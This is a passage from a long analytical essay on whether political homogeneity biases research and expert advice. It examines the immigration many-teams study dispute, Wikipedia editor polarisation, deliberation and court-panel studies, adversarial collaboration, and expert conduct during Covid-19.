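They also don't claim that anyone cheated. An honest researcher might try several models and stop at a result that makes sense to them. The data can't confirm this, because the project didn't record which models the teams tried and discarded.

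### Four teams with no one to compare them with

Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl, who had already published research on immigration and support for welfare, reproduced the numbers but rejected the conclusion. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (2026), they attribute the result to three modelling decisions, most importantly how the analysis handled academic disciplines.

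The raw gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams is only 0.033 (0.014 minus −0.019). Weighting the models so that each team counts equally widens the gap, and controlling for discipline widens it further. The figures below come from Borjas and Breznau's supplementary tables.

| Comparison of pro- and anti-immigration teams | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Teams weighted equally, no controls | 0.05 | 0.03 |
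| Control for disciplines only | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| All controls (main estimate) | 0.085 | 0.031 |
| All controls, counting only the lead author's discipline | 0.068 | 0.028 |
| All controls, with a category for every combination of disciplines | 0.080 | 0.032 |

Controls more often shrink a correlation than enlarge it. When they enlarge it, statisticians call this suppression, and according to the blog post, Auspurg and Brüderl regard it as a warning sign unless the researchers can explain it in advance. Suppression can be genuine. For example, if the discipline most favourable to immigration also taught methods that produce low estimates, the two tendencies would cancel out in the raw averages. Borjas and Breznau have a good general reason to control for discipline, since training can affect both politics and methods, but it doesn't explain why the control should enlarge the gap.

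Auspurg and Brüderl have a simpler explanation. The main analysis sorted teams by discipline in a way that left four teams each alone in a category, so it effectively excluded their 80 estimates, which contradicted the claim about ideology.

A toy example with five teams shows how this happens. Suppose their estimates are as follows:

| Discipline | Anti-immigration team | Pro-immigration team |
|---|---|---|
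| Sociology | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Political science | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| Economics | 0.10 | none |

The pro-immigration teams average 0.05 and the anti-immigration teams about 0.013, so the raw gap is about 0.037. A model that controls for discipline has a separate constant for each discipline and estimates the gap only from differences within disciplines. The gap is 0.08 in both sociology and political science, so the model's estimate is 0.08.

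The economists are in the dataset, but their estimate does not affect this result. They are the only team in their category, so the model can fit their estimate perfectly by setting the constant for economics to 0.10. If they had reported 0.50 or −0.30 instead, the constant would change and the gap would still be 0.08.

If the researcher had instead put economics and political science in one category, the economists' high estimate would have counted against the theory, and the reported gap would have fallen from 0.08 to about 0.046. So the result can depend heavily on how finely a researcher divides the disciplines, especially with only nine teams on one side.

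It is doubtful that this was a coding error. A model that controls for discipline is supposed to ignore a team with no comparable teams, because it can't separate the effect of that team's politics from the effect of its training. Auspurg and Brüderl wrote in the preprint of their comment that the analysis had "excluded" the four teams, and the later version has the more accurate "effectively excluded". Still, readers needed to know that the analysis of 71 teams drew its evidence about ideology from 67 at most, and that the other four had results in the opposite direction.

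The supplementary tables contain a partial answer to the objection. When teams are classified only by their lead author's discipline, the categories are broader and presumably fewer teams are alone in one. The gap is still 0.068, which is smaller than the main estimate but far from zero.

The other two decisions are how to measure the outcome and how to weight the models. Auspurg and Brüderl report that the effect of ideology is also indistinguishable from zero with the choices Breznau and colleagues made in 2022. Researchers can have good reasons to change methods between papers, but a change that turns a null result into a significant one needs a careful defence, particularly because Breznau worked on both papers.

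### The reply and the limits of both sides' evidence

Both sides tested many versions of the analysis and got opposite results. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 models and found a significant effect in 88% of them. According to the blog post, Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 models with different controls, discipline categories and weights, and found no significant effect in 81. The three exceptions, all from the original paper, were its main analysis and two close variants.

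Neither count settles the matter, because each side chose which models to include and all of them come from the same few teams. Borjas and Breznau also counted results as significant at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. In *The new rule in economics*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) mocks this threshold and points to a table in their reply where results get a star at the 20% level. Readers of his blog answered that a star at 10% is common in economics, and the main estimate, with a p-value of 0.008, is significant at the usual 5% level anyway. Gelman's more serious criticism is that the data are noisy and the researchers should have been open about it. He also objects to treating an effect as zero just because it misses a threshold.

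The blog post makes that mistake when it suggests that the data inadvertently show no detectable bias. With a standard error of 0.031, the true gap would have to be at least about 0.087 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A gap that size is roughly 70% of the distance between the lowest and highest tenths of the estimates. A much smaller bias could matter in real research, and this study would usually miss it.

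Borjas and Breznau answered the comment in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026). They call the claim of a coding error "simply false" and see no new evidence that would require a correction. They add that they had already acknowledged the small sample and their reliance on data from a study designed for another purpose. The original paper describes its evidence as exploratory, but its abstract states the finding without that qualification.

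A preprint of the reply also suggests that the critics are biased, claiming that Auspurg and Brüderl have published checks of more than ten studies and found every one of them fragile. That record might reflect a taste for debunking, but people who check other researchers' work tend to pick results they already doubt. Either way, it has no bearing on whether four teams dropped out of this analysis. As of early October 2026, there was no sign of a correction or ruling from Science Advances, which published the original paper.

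The critics make the stronger case about robustness. The study gives some reason to suspect that researchers' views on immigration affect their analyses, but the evidence is weak because the result depends so much on how one classifies a few teams. The earlier text analysis of economists has less of this problem because it covers far more people.

### Individual bias and the makeup of a field

Heterodox Academy reads the study as substantial evidence for viewpoint diversity in research, though it notes that Borjas and Breznau don't say so themselves. Their caution is justified, because even a secure result would show at most that individual researchers' politics affect how they analyse data, not that a politically homogeneous field does worse work than a mixed one. The project didn't assign people to mixed and uniform teams, and Borjas and Breznau didn't compare the two. Their three categories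 don't separate mixed teams from uniform ones, since a team with one restrictionist and two moderates counted as anti-immigration.

A rough calculation shows how much a field's makeup might matter if the main estimate were right and causal. Relative to moderate teams, pro-immigration teams' estimates were 0.027 higher and anti-immigration teams' were 0.057 lower. With the actual mix of 31 pro-immigration, 31 moderate and 9 anti-immigration teams, the overall average is about 0.005 above the moderate teams' average. With 20 teams on each side and the same 31 moderate teams, it would be about 0.008 below the moderate teams' average.

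So balancing the field would lower the average estimate by about 0.013, which is small compared with the differences between teams. The change could be larger if researchers on opposite sides corrected one another's work, but these teams worked separately. No one knows the true effect of immigration on support for social programmes, so the study can't show whether a more balanced field would produce more accurate estimates.

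## Wikipedia, discussion groups and courts: mixed and one-sided groups compared

Unlike the immigration teams, Wikipedia's editors often have to write with people whose politics differ from their own. Wikipedia has only one article on each subject, so a liberal and a conservative who both care about the free market end up rewriting the same text.

### Balanced teams on Wikipedia

Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019), in *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, collected about 233,000 English-language articles on politics, social issues and science, and asked whether the politics of an article's editors predicted its quality. They inferred those politics from what people edited. Wikipedia files some articles under American conservatism and others under American liberalism. If someone wrote K bytes of text in these two groups of articles, X of them in the conservative group, the estimated conservative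 share is

(X + a) / (K + a + b)

Here a and b represent a record of neutral editing that every editor is assumed to start with. The researchers then rescaled the result to run from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). The starting record keeps occasional editors' scores near the middle. If a and b were both 1,000 bytes, for example, someone who added 100 bytes to conservative articles and nothing to liberal ones would score 0.05, while someone who added 20,000 would score 0.91.

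A team's "polarisation" is the variance of its editors' scores. It is high when a team has committed editors from both sides, and low when its editors all lean the same way or all score near the middle.

The scores measure editors' politics only roughly. In two small surveys of American editors, they correlated with party identification at 0.35 and with self-described ideology at 0.25. One likely reason is that people also edit pages about politicians they dislike. The researchers initially classed Ronald Reagan's page as fully conservative, but when they recalculated each article's leaning from the people who edited it, the page scored 0.014, almost neutral. The link between polarisation and quality remained after this change.

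To measure quality, the researchers used a program trained on articles that Wikipedia's editors had graded, from "stub" (lowest) to "featured article" (highest). "Quality" here therefore means what Wikipedia's editors reward, which may differ from accuracy. According to the 2017 draft of *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, the program picks the right one of six grades 62.9% of the time and is within one grade 90.7% of the time.

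More polarised teams had better articles in all three areas. The odds ratios in the table come from the draft, which controlled for article length, the number of edits and other factors. An odds ratio above 1 means that more polarisation goes with better odds of a higher grade. The last row is calculated from the row above it.

| | Politics | Social issues | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average polarisation of teams behind stubs | 0.042 | 0.066 | 0.060 |
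| Average polarisation of teams behind featured articles | 0.102 | 0.093 | 0.090 |
| Odds ratio for one full unit of polarisation | 18.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Odds ratio for a typical difference between teams (0.048) | 1.15 | 1.04 | 1.03 |

The figure of 18.9 is for a full unit of polarisation, which is more than the gap between the least and most polarised teams in the data. A typical difference in polarisation between two teams is associated with about 15% better odds of a higher grade in politics, and only 3 or 4% in the other areas. The science result is based on only the 4.3% of science editors who had also edited political articles, because the researchers could not score the others.

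Shi and colleagues report that balanced teams of partisans outperformed both one-sided teams and teams of moderates. The comparison with moderates is less convincing, because anyone who contributes little to political articles scores near zero and so counts as a moderate. A "moderate" team may therefore consist of people who only correct punctuation. The researchers controlled for overall editing activity, but a very active editor can have no interest in the article's subject.

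### How the editors argued, and who stayed to argue

Wikipedia editors discuss changes to each article on its "talk page". Polarised teams wrote more on these pages, and with less abuse. The most polarised third of teams covered a 5.6% narrower range of subjects than the least polarised third, but used a 23.4% more varied vocabulary. They seem to have concentrated on the points in dispute and described them in competing terms.

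They also cited Wikipedia's rules more, especially those that require a neutral point of view and forbid original research. Shi and colleagues used a model to estimate how much of the link between polarisation and quality each of these habits explains. The narrower focus accounts for 37%, the calmer tone for 22%, the volume of debate for 20%, the varied vocabulary for 16% and the citing of rules for 6%. The model doesn't fit the data especially well, so the exact shares are doubtful.

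Rules may still matter despite their small share, because every article in the study was subject to them, whether or not anyone cited them, and administrators could lock a page or ban a persistent offender. The comparison can't show how the same people would have behaved without those limits. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), a comparison of the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, also treats a politically divided body of editors as a strength of the Serbian edition.

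Editors chose which articles to work on, so it is hard to tell cause from effect. People who keep working with political opponents may be unusually patient and might write good articles with anyone. An important subject may also attract both editors from each side and the effort that makes an article good. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that randomly assembled teams might show no benefit. They reply that Wikipedia has no serious rival, so anyone who wants to influence what the public reads about climate change has to deal with the other side there. That explains why partisans edit the same article but not who stays after the first argument, and those who leave in disgust have less chance to affect the text.

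### Partners chosen at random

An experiment can remove this problem. In *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation*, Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) recruited 432 Democrats and Republicans online to write notes, similar to Community Notes on the social network X, that add missing context to misleading political posts. Each person wrote a note alone, then discussed it by chat with a randomly chosen partner and agreed on a joint version. Experts rated the notes' helpfulness from 0 to 10.

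Joint notes scored 3.4 on average and individual notes 2.9. Everyone wrote alone first, so part of that gain may come from having a second attempt. This matters less when comparing types of pair, because all pairs had the same two attempts. On posts from Republican accounts, mixed pairs improved by 0.78 points and pairs of Republicans by 0.11. Pairs of Democrats did about as well as pairs of Republicans, so the post's political opponents had no advantage when they worked only with each other. On posts from Democratic accounts, the pair's makeup made no clear difference.

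The benefit for Republican posts is barely statistically significant, and it is one of four similar comparisons. If the makeup of a pair had no effect and the four tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 19%. The experiment therefore supports mixing only weakly, though it used random assignment and had judges rate the work itself.

### One-sided discussion

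Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day*, studied groups with no political mix. They brought together 63 Colorado citizens to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups were from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and the others were from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative.

On all three subjects the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, so the two cities ended up further apart than they had started. Disagreement within the groups also shrank. Psychologists call this movement group polarisation: like-minded people who talk to one another move further in the direction they already leaned. (The "polarised" teams on Wikipedia were the opposite kind of group, with members on both sides.)

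The loss of internal disagreement affects how outsiders should interpret an expert consensus. Sixty people who reach the same view separately provide much stronger evidence for it than sixty who reach it by talking among themselves, but a poll would show the same result in both cases.

Still, the experiment had no mixed groups, so it can't show whether adding a few conservatives in Boulder would have stopped the shift in opinion. It also can't show that anyone's judgment got worse, because a more extreme view can be more accurate, and researchers can't mark people right or wrong on whether the state should recognise civil unions. The participants were also ordinary citizens, whereas experts may already know more of the opposing arguments, or may simply have more material to defend what they already think.

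### One colleague from the other party

The work of federal appeals courts in the United States is closer to expert work, and these courts assign judges to panels of three at random. Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004) used this random assignment as a natural experiment in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*. They examined 4,958 published decisions in areas such as affirmative action, sex discrimination and environmental regulation, and classified judges by the party of the president who appointed them.

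In the areas of law where the parties differed, Democratic appointees voted for the liberal side 45% of the time when sitting with two Republican appointees, 51% with one colleague from each party and 63% with two other Democratic appointees. Republican appointees did so 30%, 35% and 44% of the time when sitting with two other Republican appointees, one colleague from each party and two Democratic appointees. A Republican appointee with two Democratic colleagues therefore voted much like a Democratic appointee with two Republican colleagues. Across all the cases, the party of a judge's colleagues predicted the judge's vote about as well as the judge's own party did.

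Some difference between panels would appear even if judges ignored each other, because a majority decides. If each of three judges votes for the liberal side with probability p, at least two of them do so with probability

p²(3 − 2p)

In the areas where panels differed, Republican appointees cast liberal votes 34% of the time and Democratic appointees 50%. The table compares what independent voting would produce with what panels decided.

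| Panel | Liberal rulings expected from independent voting | Actual liberal rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Three Republicans | 27% | 29% |
| Two Republicans, one Democrat | 34% | 36% |
| One Republican, two Democrats | 42% | 49% |
| Three Democrats | 50% | 64% |

Replacing one Democrat on an all-Democratic panel with a Republican lowers the share of liberal rulings by 15 points, nearly twice the 8 points that the new judge's vote alone would explain. Replacing one Republican on an all-Republican panel with a Democrat raises the share by 7 points, no more than the new judge's vote would explain. In these figures, a lone outsider has extra influence only when the majority is Democratic. Sunstein and colleagues call such comparisons tentative, because judges always vote alongside colleagues and nobody knows how each would vote alone.

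The pattern has exceptions. In abortion and death-penalty cases, Republican and Democratic appointees voted differently but their colleagues made no difference, presumably because judges' convictions on these subjects are too strong. In criminal appeals, disputes over the taking of private property and challenges to Congress's power over commerce, the two groups voted almost alike, regardless of who else was on the panel. Sunstein and colleagues suggest that clear precedent or a shared view of the law may explain this. In race discrimination cases, all-Republican panels ruled for the plaintiff 43% of the time, while panels of two Republicans and one Democrat did so only 31% of the time. The researchers had no good explanation for this difference.

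Because judges are assigned to panels at random, the court data are stronger evidence of cause than the Wikipedia data. Judges are trained and bound by written rules, yet they decided similar cases differently because of who sat with them. But there is no independent way to check which rulings were correct. Mixed panels' rulings fall between those of the two kinds of one-sided panel, and the middle position isn't always correct.

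### How colleagues change one another

One explanation for both the Colorado and the court results is that a one-sided group has a limited pool of arguments. Suppose each of six liberals knows three arguments for a policy and one against it, with no overlap. After a full discussion, they will all have heard 18 arguments in favour and six against. The lead for the arguments in favour has grown from two to twelve, so people who count arguments will feel surer, even though nobody has been dishonest or suppressed anything. A conservative in the group would bring different arguments.

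People also want their companions' approval. Someone who considers herself firmly liberal may move further left when she finds that everyone else in the room is at least as liberal as she is. Hearing others confirm an opinion can also make it feel safer to hold.

The Colorado experiment helps a little to separate these explanations. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010), in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, report that even people's anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike after the discussion. If members had only been pretending to agree, they should have returned to their old views when they answered anonymously. But people can sincerely change their minds in order to fit in, so the result doesn't show that the arguments caused the shift. The result also weakens the case that anonymity protects peer review from groupthink.

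Court votes are public and signed, so it is harder to infer motives from them. A Republican judge who joins two Democrats may have been persuaded, may have private doubts but think a dissent isn't worth the trouble, or may have traded her vote for a more cautious opinion. Sunstein and colleagues say they can't distinguish these possibilities with their data.

They also describe a "whistleblower effect", in which a lone judge from the other party makes it harder for the majority to ignore existing law. This mechanism matters most to the claim about quality, because an error that a dissenter can prove is an error regardless of anyone's politics. The voting data provide only indirect evidence for it, since a majority casts the same votes whether it gives way to a good legal point or gives way to avoid conflict.

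Miller and Curry (2017), in *Small-Group Dynamics, Ideology, and Decision Making on the US Courts of Appeals*, found that judges who specialise in an area of law vote more ideologically in it, and that colleagues are especially likely to follow the specialist's ideological position. If researchers behave similarly, a mixed committee could still adopt the political position of whichever member knows the subject best. The split among the few specialists on each question would then matter more than an even split across the profession.

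Of these sources, only the Wikipedia talk pages let the researchers observe the arguing on a large scale. More debate, in more varied terms, is consistent with opponents supplying missing arguments, but also with good editors enjoying arguing.

### When mixing fails

In Shi and colleagues' survey, Wikipedia editors also described fights over political content. One said that after a bitter dispute, an article related to homosexuality was now "in a better state". Fights were more hostile, and often ended in a ban, when a lone editor tried to correct an article that a like-minded group maintained. So a single dissenter, which is all that many academic departments could offer, may be much worse off than a member of an evenly matched team. The researchers found no sign that too much polarisation lowered article quality, but among the most polarised 5% of teams, greater polarisation was no longer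 associated with better articles.

Even successful mixed teams can be unpleasant to belong to. Shi and colleagues cite research in which members of diverse teams thought their work was worse than it was. Respondents to Shi and colleagues' own survey complained about having to convince stubborn opponents of things they thought obvious. People who can choose their colleagues will therefore tend to make their teams less mixed, even where the mixture improves the work.

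The danger in courts is that a judge on a politically mixed panel may sign an opinion she doubts without recording her objection, so the published decision appears unanimous.

Knowing a partner's party can by itself make collaboration less productive. Juncosa and colleagues told roughly half of the pairs, chosen at random, which party their partner supported. By the experts' ratings, notes improved by 0.76 points when partners didn't know each other's party and by only 0.16 when they did. Ratings by Democrats and Republicans showed the same drop. The drop also occurred in pairs from the same party, and the chats showed no statistically significant rise in disagreement, so quarrelling between opponents doesn't seem to explain it. Pairs who knew each other's party added less text to their notes, which explains only part of the gap.

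This result is better supported than the one about mixed pairs, because it compares halves of the whole sample and all three groups of raters agree. It suggests that a field gains little by recruiting people as representatives of a party. They may contribute more as colleagues who happen to think differently, if nobody mentions how they vote.

### Disagreement without new members

Adversarial collaboration is a way to organise disagreement among the people a field already has. Researchers with opposing views first agree on exactly what they disagree about. Each side writes down what it expects to find and what result would count against it. They then settle the sample, measures and analysis before anyone sees the data. They publish the results together, with separate interpretations if they still can't agree.

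In the immigration dispute, Auspurg and Brüderl objected to how Borjas and Breznau had sorted teams by discipline, but only after everyone could see which sorting favoured which conclusion. If the two pairs had set the categories beforehand, they would have had one less thing to disagree about, though there would still have been only nine anti-immigration teams.

The replication study by Reinero and colleagues is a completed example. The team reached a joint answer, but outside critics thought the test too weak. A short calculation shows why the strength of the agreed test matters. Suppose a critic is 80% sure that a bias exists and a sceptic thinks the chance is 20%. They run a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and it finds nothing.

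| Chance that the test detects a real bias | Critic's belief afterwards | Sceptic's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 3% |
| 20% | 77% | 17% |

The critic should largely change her mind after the strong test, but both sides should believe almost what they did before after the weak one, however fairly they designed it. Jussim's refusal to join an early version of the replication project was reasonable if he was right that it was weak. But a researcher who wants to avoid an unwelcome answer can give the same reason, and only an estimate of the test's power, made in advance, can distinguish the two cases.

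The method requires opponents who dispute the claim, but they don't have to vote differently, so it can be used in a field with almost no conservatives. When a dispute does follow party lines, though, the work falls on very few people. In a field of 200 researchers with 6% conservatives, 60 such projects would mean five for each of the 12 conservatives, on top of their own research.

It also needs a dispute to start from. If everyone in a field accepts a label such as "denial", nobody will propose testing it.

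## Public health in the Covid-19 pandemic: homogeneity and policy advice

In March 2020, governments wanted advice within days on whether to close schools and businesses. That was too soon for an adversarial collaboration, which takes months, or for any good study of the new virus. In *In Covid's Wake* (2025), the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee argue that experts closed the debate too early and paid too little attention to the costs of restrictions. They blame groupthink among educated people, most of whom side with the Democrats. *COVID and the Craving for Certainty*, a review from the Acton Institute, a conservative think tank, goes further and describes university experts as "mostly uniform in their partisan and ideological leanings".

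The evidence for that uniformity is indirect. In Mounk's interview *Frances Lee & Stephen Macedo on Why Institutions Failed During COVID*, Macedo points out that the share of Democrats with a college degree has more than doubled in about 30 years, while the share of Republicans with one has stayed near 30%. These figures are weak evidence about epidemiologists in particular.

### From closing to reopening

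Before 2020, pandemic planners doubted that closures would do much good. In November 2019 the World Health Organization (WHO) reviewed measures such as masks and school closures and found the evidence for them weak. Planners also warned that closures would hurt children and poorer people most.

Macedo and Lee attribute the reversal to a few events early in 2020. A WHO mission to China praised the lockdown in Wuhan and urged other countries to copy it, and Italy then showed that a democracy could impose one. On 16 March a team at Imperial College London projected 2.2 million American deaths by August if governments did nothing. Several prominent epidemiologists objected in newspapers that month, but such objections had largely disappeared by May.

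The experts' politics don't explain the first closures very well. A Republican White House recommended them, governors of both parties imposed them, and 87% of Americans approved. The parties split over reopening. In Grossmann's interview *How Policymakers and Experts Failed the COVID test*, Lee says stay-at-home orders lasted about 30 days on average in Republican states and about 73 in Democratic ones.

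School closures are Macedo and Lee's best example. Doctors knew by late January 2020 that the disease rarely killed the young. Sweden kept schools open for children under 16, and by early summer its teachers had fared no worse than other workers. European education ministers heard in May and June that reopening schools had not spread the virus. Yet nearly half of American public schools were still closed in March 2021, according to the Harvard Gazette's *What we still need to learn from pandemic* (2025). An area's vote was the best predictor of whether its schools reopened, ahead of local infection rates and the strength of teachers' unions. Reading and maths scores on the main national test then had their largest recorded fall, and chronic absence roughly doubled.

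It is less clear that experts kept the schools closed. The public health lawyer Wendy Parmet (2026) notes in *Reflections and Revisionism* that many of her colleagues objected when states reopened bars before schools. A critic wrote in a letter in Princeton Alumni Weekly that publications from the summer of 2020 clearly described both the harms of closing schools and the limited benefits. Parents also had a say, and in Democratic cities, as the interviewer points out in Vanable's *ABC Interview* (2025), black and Hispanic parents were the most reluctant to send their children back.

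One reversal does look political. In the summer of 2020, the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended reopening schools, then retreated after President Trump called for the same thing. Infections were rising in much of the country at the time, so the Academy may also have had medical reasons.

### Whether the restrictions saved lives

Macedo and Lee compared Covid deaths across the 50 states. They found no statistically significant difference in deaths before vaccines arrived between Republican-led and Democratic-led states, even after allowing for the shares of elderly, uninsured and obese residents. They conclude there is no evidence that longer closures reduced deaths.

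The absence of a significant difference doesn't show that restrictions had no effect. New York and New Jersey lost thousands of people in the first wave, before their orders could do much, and those early deaths are included in the Democratic states' toll. Parmet adds that infected people cross state lines and that the comparison doesn't seem to account for how well people complied. On compliance, Lee replies that Democrats also stayed at home and wore masks more, so both policy and behaviour should have favoured Democratic states. That makes her result more surprising, but it doesn't correct for the timing of the first wave.

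Other researchers disagree with the book. Parmet cites a 2024 study by Christopher Ruhm that linked state restrictions to fewer deaths over the first two years of the pandemic. That period includes the vaccine rollout, which may partly explain why Ruhm's findings differ from the book's. Parmet also cites a review of workplace measures that found both benefits and unwanted effects. The critic in Princeton Alumni Weekly estimates that 300,000 American deaths could have been prevented before vaccines were widely available, mostly through measures short of a lockdown.

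These findings also concern different policies. A ban on indoor concerts might save many lives and do little harm even if closing schools for a year saved hardly any, and a single score for "stringency" would hide this difference. According to a 2025 post on the legal blog Balkinization, the book's criticism is effective against overconfident experts but far more doubtful against the policy decisions themselves.

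### The Great Barrington Declaration

On 4 October 2020, Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard published the Great Barrington Declaration. They wrote it at a meeting hosted by the American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank. They proposed "focused protection", under which people at minimal risk would live normally and build up immunity by catching the virus, while society shielded those at high risk.

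It was clear by then that age made an enormous difference to the risk of dying, but nobody knew how long immunity would last or exactly when a vaccine would arrive. Eighty researchers replied in The Lancet with the John Snow Memorandum, which called the plan "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by the scientific evidence", according to Queen Mary University of London's *Herd immunity in COVID-19 control is a 'dangerous fallacy'*. They wanted to hold down infections until vaccines came, which they expected within months.

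A short calculation shows one difficulty with the Declaration. If each case would infect R others when nobody is immune, an epidemic starts to shrink once the immune share of the population exceeds

1 − 1/R

The original virus had an R of roughly 2.5 to 3, so herd immunity required about 60 to 67% of people to be immune. Parmet cites an estimate that more than 176 million Americans had a condition that put them at high risk, which leaves at most 47% of a population of about 331 million. Even if everyone in that remainder had caught the virus, too few people would have been immune. If only people over 65 count as vulnerable, the rest make up about 83% of the population, which is enough for herd immunity, but the people exposed would have included tens of millions of younger people with high-risk conditions.

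Later evidence mostly counted against the plan. The formula assumes that immunity lasts, but new variants reinfected people, and more Americans died of Covid after most restrictions ended than in 2020. Shielding was also hard. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *The Big Fail* (2023), reports that deaths in nursing homes depended above all on how far the virus had spread in the surrounding community. He does not champion lockdowns, since he considers everything except vaccines "a sideshow". Vaccination of nursing-home residents began about ten weeks after the Declaration, so delaying an infection that autumn could often prevent a death.

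Macedo and Lee concede that some dissenters also underestimated how deadly the disease was and how long it would last. A critic at Science-Based Medicine, a medical blog, complains that the book gives these errors only two sentences. Bhattacharya and Kulldorff say in Heartland Daily News (2022) that critics ignored their specific proposals for protecting vulnerable people.

Critics of the health establishment remember the episode mainly for an email that Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), sent to Anthony Fauci and others four days after the Declaration appeared. Collins called the Declaration's authors "fringe epidemiologists" and wanted "a quick and devastating published take down" of its premises. The American Institute for Economic Research later obtained the email through a records request. According to The Garrison Center's *Collins Emails Spotlight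 Bureaucracy's Attempted Subjugation of Science and Scientists*, Collins defended himself on television by saying that hundreds of thousands of people would have died under the plan. That claim is hard to check because the toll would have depended on how well the shielding worked.

Published rebuttals are a normal part of science, and the John Snow Memorandum gave reasons. But Collins ran the agency that funds much of the field, and "fringe" isn't an argument. Parmet, who rejects much of the book, calls Collins's and Fauci's efforts to quell the debate the most troubling part of the reaction. The email can't have frightened many researchers in 2020, since it stayed private until December 2021, but public attacks on the authors might have. Some scientists argued back anyway, including McKeigue (2020), an Edinburgh researcher who wrote to The Lancet against the Memorandum and posted his letter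 online.

The evidence of suppression is stronger for social media. Macedo says the Biden administration secretly pressed companies to play down posts that contradicted its policy. Lower courts found that this violated the right to free speech, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the government had broken the law.

Parmet reads the Declaration as a sign of healthy disagreement among experts. She also points out that by the summer of 2020 most governors were closer to its position than to its opponents'. So the experts who won the academic argument did not control policy in most states, but their lack of control doesn't settle whether they gave the dissenters a fair hearing.

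### The open letter of June 2020

In early June 2020, while many places still restricted gatherings, protests against racism and police violence spread across the United States after a police officer killed George Floyd. More than a thousand people, many of them specialists in public health or infectious disease, signed an open letter supporting the protests. They argued that racism was itself a deadly threat to health, that the protests were vital to fighting it, and that health workers should help make them safer, for example by encouraging masks and distancing. They added that they were not endorsing all gatherings, and in particular not protests against stay-at-home orders.

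Early evidence suggested that the virus spread much less easily outdoors. But crowds that shout for hours are riskier than people walking in a park, and arrests put protesters in crowded cells. The signatories judged that the cause was worth the risk, and did not claim that a good cause reduced the chance of infection.

That judgment is coherent, but training in epidemiology doesn't give anyone special authority to make it. A family that wanted a proper funeral could also say that some things are worth a risk of infection. The turnabout test from social psychology is useful here. If a thousand epidemiologists had called protests against lockdowns vital to health because unemployment and isolation also kill, most of the actual signatories would presumably have objected.

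The protests don't seem to have caused the surge in cases that many people feared. The economist Dhaval Dave and colleagues compared large American cities with and without protests and found no sign that cases grew faster in the cities with protests in the following weeks. Residents of those cities stayed at home more overall, perhaps because they avoided the crowds. The signatories couldn't have known this beforehand, so it doesn't vindicate their reasoning. The finding also suggests that officials could have been more relaxed about other outdoor gatherings, including the ones the signatories disapproved of.

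The letter is an example of politicisation, and a profession divided equally between the parties could still have produced a thousand signatures. But homogeneity may have made it easier to overlook how conservatives would see the exception for one kind of protest.

It is hard to tell whether the letter damaged trust in public health, as critics often say, because people in 2020 were also reacting to closures, changing advice on masks and an election campaign. The experiment on how Nature's endorsement of Joe Biden affected trust in the journal's Covid-19 information is better evidence about the effect of a single political act.

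### Politics or something else

Narrow training could explain why experts neglected the harms of pandemic policy, even if politics played no part. According to Lee, governments filled their advisory bodies with virologists, health officials and generalist civil servants, and consulted few other kinds of expert. Their models included deaths but not lost schooling. Parmet suggests that epidemiologists who concentrated on deaths may simply have been keeping to their own subject. Collins himself blamed this outlook in July 2023, when he told a convention of Braver Angels, a group that brings Republicans and Democrats together, that officials like him had put infinite value on saving a life and none on disrupted lives or schooling. A reviewer for The Gospel Coalition who attended calls this an "unexpected apology". Republican virologists might have neglected the same harms, while economists and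 teachers might have drawn attention to them even on a panel made up entirely of Democrats.

The June letter complicates this explanation. As Vanable points out to Macedo and Lee, public health experts showed during the protests that they could weigh social goals against the risk of infection. Politics may help explain why they weighed some goals and not others. But the people who signed the letter weren't necessarily those who advised on schools.

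Officials also wanted to be seen to act. A 2006 Institute of Medicine report had warned that politicians would be tempted in a crisis to adopt restrictions without proof that they worked. Once restrictions were in place, health officials worried that open disagreement would reduce compliance. A Stanford researcher told the Washington Post in December 2020 that public debates about lockdowns could confuse people and undermine consistent messages. This wish for a simple message probably also encouraged officials to overstate what vaccines could do. In 2021 Fauci said vaccinated people became "dead ends" for the virus, although the trials had not tested whether vaccines stopped transmission. An outbreak in Massachusetts that summer showed that vaccinated people could spread the virus.

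Macedo adds that public health is hierarchical and depends heavily on one funder, the NIH, which makes researchers reluctant to challenge senior colleagues. Recruiting more conservatives wouldn't change that. Lee admits that the book has no great explanation for why the debate closed.

Comparisons with other countries give a little evidence about the role of experts' politics. Britain's Conservative government imposed lockdowns, and Kulldorff and Bhattacharya (2022) allege that the prime minister's strategist helped organise a press campaign against the Declaration. So hostility to the dissenters didn't require a left-wing government. Most of Europe reopened its schools sooner than the United States did. If European scientists lean left as American ones do, scientists' politics alone can't explain the long American closures. Macedo and Lee emphasise partisan conflict in the United States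 and the Democrats' reaction against Trump.

Sweden rejected a full lockdown and still had some of the lowest excess mortality in Europe over the whole period. But its record is an imperfect test of lighter restrictions because it tightened its rules in late 2020, limiting public events to eight people and closing upper secondary schools, according to The American Prospect.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the experts' politics. States differed in their governors and residents, but they relied on much the same national experts. A proper test would need a politically mixed public health profession facing the same virus, or at least a comparison of the advice that Republican and Democratic specialists gave from the same evidence. Without such a test, the evidence from the pandemic shows that experts were overconfident and that party shaped policy, but not that a more mixed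 profession would have given better advice.

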